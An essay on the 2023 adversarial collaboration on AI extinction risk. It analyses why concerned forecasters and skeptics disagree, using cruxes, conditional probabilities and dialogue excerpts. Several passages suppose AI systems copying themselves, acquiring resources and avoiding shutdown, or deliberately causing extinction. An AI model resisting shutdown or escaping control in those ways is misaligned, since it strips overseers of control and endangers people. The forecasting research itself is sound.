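Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose car keeps speeding up because the accelerator is stuck. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but thought death was very likely unless someone fixed the engine. Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but thought predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1.

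Wesley then asked Blake to break down the forecast. Did Blake think that AI far more capable than humans would arrive but do no harm, or that it would arrive too late to matter this century? Blake didn't rule out either, and added that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley could accept all of this, but replied, "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that."

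Near the end of the call, the moderator suggested that the missing piece might be that Blake was reserving a lot of probability for the many outcomes nobody had thought of. Blake said that might be a fair description. Wesley thought it was close, but wanted to know why humans would end up fine in nearly all of those outcomes.

The forecast depends heavily on the answer to that question. Suppose, to invent a figure, that Blake puts 90% of the probability on futures nobody has thought of. If one in ten of those futures ends in catastrophe, Blake's forecast has to be at least 9%. For the forecast to stay at one in a thousand, at most about one in 900 of them can end in catastrophe. So Wesley's failure to derive the forecast did lead to a proposition that would change the forecast, and that neither of them had stated clearly earlier in the call.

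This crux was less useful than it sounds, because nobody can observe what share of unimagined futures are fatal, and Wesley thought forecasts couldn't resolve most of the disagreements with Blake. The example is also a single conversation, which Rosenberg and colleagues chose to print. And Wesley found the gap by asking about Blake's reasons, and would have learned much less from guessing Blake's number wrong.

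### Ordinary reasons for a wrong prediction

A forecaster may know which proposition matters and still misjudge how likely the other side thinks it is. One question in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic gave it 1%. A concerned participant who guessed 10% for the skeptics would have been ten times too high, even though both groups had discussed the subject.

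Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study's report, pointed out that two people may also picture different events when they imagine the same question resolving "yes". For example, if the question is "Will an AI resist being shut down?", someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system holding off a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. They will then give very different forecasts for what follows a "yes", even if they would agree completely about any particular event.

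The METR question seems to have had this problem. Kim, a skeptic, would have raised their forecast from 0.02% to 5% after a "yes", and described an AI virus that nobody could detect or hunt down. Ume, from the concerned group, would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, because Ume thought a system that powerful would most likely let people see what it could do only if it was aligned. James, another skeptic, noted that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely". If Kim had tried to predict Ume's answer, the error would have been enormous because they had different kinds of AI in mind.

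The main question could also be misread. After Rosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) posted a summary of the study on LessWrong, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a reader objected to its focus on extinction. This reader's probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but they thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. If such a person gave a 25% chance of AI ending in disaster, someone who took "disaster" to mean extinction would put that person's probability of extinction at 25% instead of about 5%. A commenter also asked what avoiding shutdown in the wild meant in the METR question. The wording seemed to allow either renting computers from several cloud companies, so that surviving copies can replace deleted ones, or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

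False consensus can also produce a wrong prediction without any hidden crux, and may have done so among the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament.

Sometimes the camp itself is divided. Participants forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and how that would affect the risk. Six of the 11 concerned participants said such growth would make them less worried, and five said more. Vincent, who thought it would be a sign of very powerful AI, would have put the risk at 60%. Stella would have put it at 1%, because the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so such growth would mean people had learned to control AI. The group's median given such growth was 26%, far from either forecast.

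Low effort is probably a common explanation for a failure to understand. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the crux questions, but they answered one twice, first quickly and then at length. It asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In the quick version, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. In the version meant to take about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than it would have been without the disasters. Only eight concerned participants answered the first version and seven the second, so chance may explain part of the change. Still, a skeptic who had correctly predicted the quick answer would have been badly wrong about the slower one.

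### How much a failed prediction proves

With so many other explanations, the strength of the evidence depends on how often predictions fail when there is no hidden crux. Here is an invented example. Before the test, Dev thinks there is a 30% chance that he and Clara have an unidentified crux. He also thinks such a crux would make his prediction fail 80% of the time. If b is the chance of failure without one, Bayes' rule gives:

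chance of an unidentified crux after a failure = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × b)

| Failure rate without a hidden crux (b) | Chance of a hidden crux after a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

Dev's failure raises the probability of an unidentified crux from 30% to only 41% if half of all other tests fail too, but to 77% if only a tenth of them do. If 80% of them fail, the probability stays at 30% whether Dev passes or fails.

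An organizer could estimate b by having the same people predict their opponents on subjects where everyone already knows why they disagree. Having them predict their own camp would also help. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were no better than the superforecasters at predicting other experts, so b may be well above a tenth.

The 80% is doubtful too. If Dev copies a forecast that Clara's camp has published, his success isn't evidence against a hidden crux. Ten failures by Dev's colleagues also aren't ten separate pieces of evidence if they all read the same blogs and make the same mistake.

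### Finding the part that is wrong

Dev could learn more by predicting the parts of a forecast as well as the total. The METR question shows how this works for AI risk. Let C be a "yes" on that question and U an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. For anyone whose beliefs are consistent:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

Suppose the skeptics give C a 1% chance and put the risk at 2% if C happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Their forecast is then 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%. The table compares their answers with four invented opponents' predictions of them.

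| | Chance of C | Risk if C | Risk if not C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skeptics | 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Priya's prediction | 25% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.58% |
| Quinn's prediction | 1% | 48% | 0.1% | 0.58% |
| Rosa's prediction | 1% | 2% | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| Sam's prediction | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

(The 1% and 25% chances of C are the two groups' real medians, and so is the skeptics' 0.1%. The 2% is invented. Rosenberg and colleagues give the skeptics' real median for the risk after a "yes" as 1% in one place and 0.25% in another.)

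Priya, Quinn and Rosa all predict 0.58%, nearly five times too high, but they have misunderstood different things. Priya assumes that the skeptics think dangerous capabilities are as likely as the concerned group does. The skeptics could correct this just by telling her their number. Quinn is wrong about how the skeptics would react to C, perhaps because he imagines a more alarming "yes" than they do.

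Rosa knows what the skeptics think about C, but she hasn't allowed for something else that keeps their forecast low when C doesn't happen. It might be a familiar argument, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, so she should split the 0.1% again using that argument. If she has worked through every reason the skeptics can name and still overestimates what is left, an unidentified crux becomes a much better explanation.

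Sam gets two parts wrong, but the errors cancel out, so his total is exactly right. He would get full marks in a contest scored only on the total.

The study could detect forecasts that didn't follow from their parts only in extreme cases. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their overall forecast, P(C), and the risk if C happened, then used these answers to calculate the risk if C didn't happen. The parts therefore had to add up to the overall forecast. Only six of 647 sets of answers implied a probability below zero. Asking directly for the risk if C didn't happen would have caught people who, like the skeptic who was hedging up, gave an overall forecast that their reasons didn't support.

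The study does have real figures for a different breakdown, by type of outcome. These are the median chances each group gave to several outcomes by 2100:

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI or its misuse at least halves the population without causing extinction | 5% | 1% |
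| Humans use AI in ways that make life very bad for most people | 2% | 4% |

The groups differed by more than 6 in log odds on whether AI will intentionally cause extinction, but by less than 2 on whether it will halve the population. The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. A concerned participant who thought skeptics were optimistic about technology would have got that last answer wrong, and might have learned from the mistake that the skeptics' doubts are mainly about extinction.

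### When people understand each other and still disagree

The 2023 results suggest that misunderstanding is not a good sign of an unidentified crux. If it were, people who understood each other well should already have found most of their cruxes, and settling those should bring them much closer together. The groups summarized each other's arguments well, came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes with the organizers, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. But settling the METR question, which was among the best that would resolve by 2030, would close only about 5% of the gap.

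The figure comes from the median pair of opponents, Blake and Yael. Blake's forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.20% and Yael's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake put the chance of a "yes" on the METR question at 15%. A "yes" would have raised Blake's forecast to 0.22%, and a "no" would have lowered it to 0.196%. Yael put the chance of a "yes" at 31.5%. Yael's forecast would have risen to 30.5% after a "yes" and fallen to 19.4% after a "no".

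A "yes" would therefore widen the gap to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Averaging their odds of a "yes" gives a joint probability of 22%, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, less than 5% below where they started. Rosenberg and colleagues' figure of 5.35% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. If the gap narrows, it will mostly be because nothing alarming happens by 2030 and Yael becomes a little less worried.

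Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So they can't regard any question as likely to change their mind. But a single crux can still account for a large gap if people disagree strongly enough about whether it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, but she gives that a 1% chance and he gives it 44%. Learning whether this happened would end nearly all of their disagreement. The researchers found no question like that in their study. They also didn't ask what people would conclude if several cruxes resolved the same way, and those cruxes together might have explained more of the gap than any one of them.

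### Cruxes that resolve too late

Perhaps the important events will come after 2030. Participants estimated when, if ever, AI would first lead to extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The medians were:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

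(The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median.) Over a thousand years, the groups nearly agreed. The skeptics mostly expected the trouble later, and nothing METR finds by 2030 can be strong evidence about the 22nd century.

This explains well why questions about 2030 did so little to narrow the disagreement, though waiting longer wouldn't necessarily help. The question about economic growth by 2070 was more informative for the concerned group than any question resolving by 2030, but it was almost uninformative for the median skeptic, and learning the answer would have moved the typical pair of opponents further apart. The groups' agreement about a broad set of bad outcomes over a thousand years also doesn't explain why the concerned group's probability that AI would deliberately wipe people out this century was hundreds of times higher than the skeptics'.

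### Different worldviews

Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents after humans appeared. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

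They also disagreed about arguments with many steps. The concerned group was willing to rely on them where there was no precedent. Blake thought reality usually overwhelms theory, and cited the population bomb, the panic over Halley's Comet and the Y2K bug as fears that had once seemed well reasoned.

This fits the call between Blake and Wesley, and it would explain why weeks of argument achieved so little, since another long argument won't help someone who distrusts long arguments in general. But the evidence is the researchers' interpretation of what people wrote, and they did not measure anyone's worldview. A general belief in slow change is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the 90% chance the skeptics gave to powerful AI by 2100.

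Forecasts on an unrelated subject would be a better test. If the skeptics also expected slower progress than the concerned participants in fields such as fusion power or gene therapy, their disagreement about AI would look like part of a broader disagreement. They would still have a crux, which is whether to trust long arguments, since a person who came to trust them would probably change their forecast. But both sides can already name that crux, and what they lack is a way to settle it.

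### Trust in one's own side

Each group's most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. The median skeptic would not have changed their forecast at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds. Gus explained that those researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their views weren't convincing now, a change in those views might not be either.

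Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people they trusted had changed their minds, important new evidence must have turned up. They doubt that participants were simply planning to follow their friends. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes a shared crux harder to find, because each side discounts the people the other side would cite.

Distrust may also be a result of the disagreement. Someone who is sure that the alignment researchers are wrong about AI has good reason to think less of their judgment. If so, distrust helps sustain the disagreement but does not explain how it began.

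### Whether anything is still unnamed

None of this rules out an unidentified crux. The organizers collected forecasts on only a few dozen of the 250 ideas, and they admit that they may have missed the best ones. Some cruxes had already been identified but still needed a question that tested them well. For example, both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but the median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast if researchers published four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030. Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley thought everything depended on who judged them.

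Rosenberg and colleagues think the main disagreements are about how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant way, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They could test whether that list is complete by asking the skeptics to suppose that the concerned group is right about all four. If the skeptics' forecasts then rose to about the concerned group's level under the same assumptions, an unidentified crux could explain little of the disagreement. If the skeptics still said 1%, either something was missing from the list or they hadn't really accepted the assumptions.

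Wesley tried something similar on the call. He asked Blake to imagine that aliens far more intelligent than humans arrived on Earth, didn't care about people, and wanted an atmosphere without oxygen. Would Blake expect humans to die out, or to survive because they are so hard to kill? Wesley said that if Blake would be terrified of the aliens but not of AI, they could discuss whether AI would ever be like the aliens. Blake agreed, but didn't make clear to what, and never gave a number.

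Dev and Clara could do the same with timelines. Dev asks Clara to list every reason she expects a later date than he does, and then to suppose that he is right about all of them. If her median moves from 2055 to 2031, her list accounts for 24 of the 26 years between them, and they can argue about those reasons. If it moves only to 2048, her list accounts for seven years, and they should look for a reason she hasn't thought to mention.
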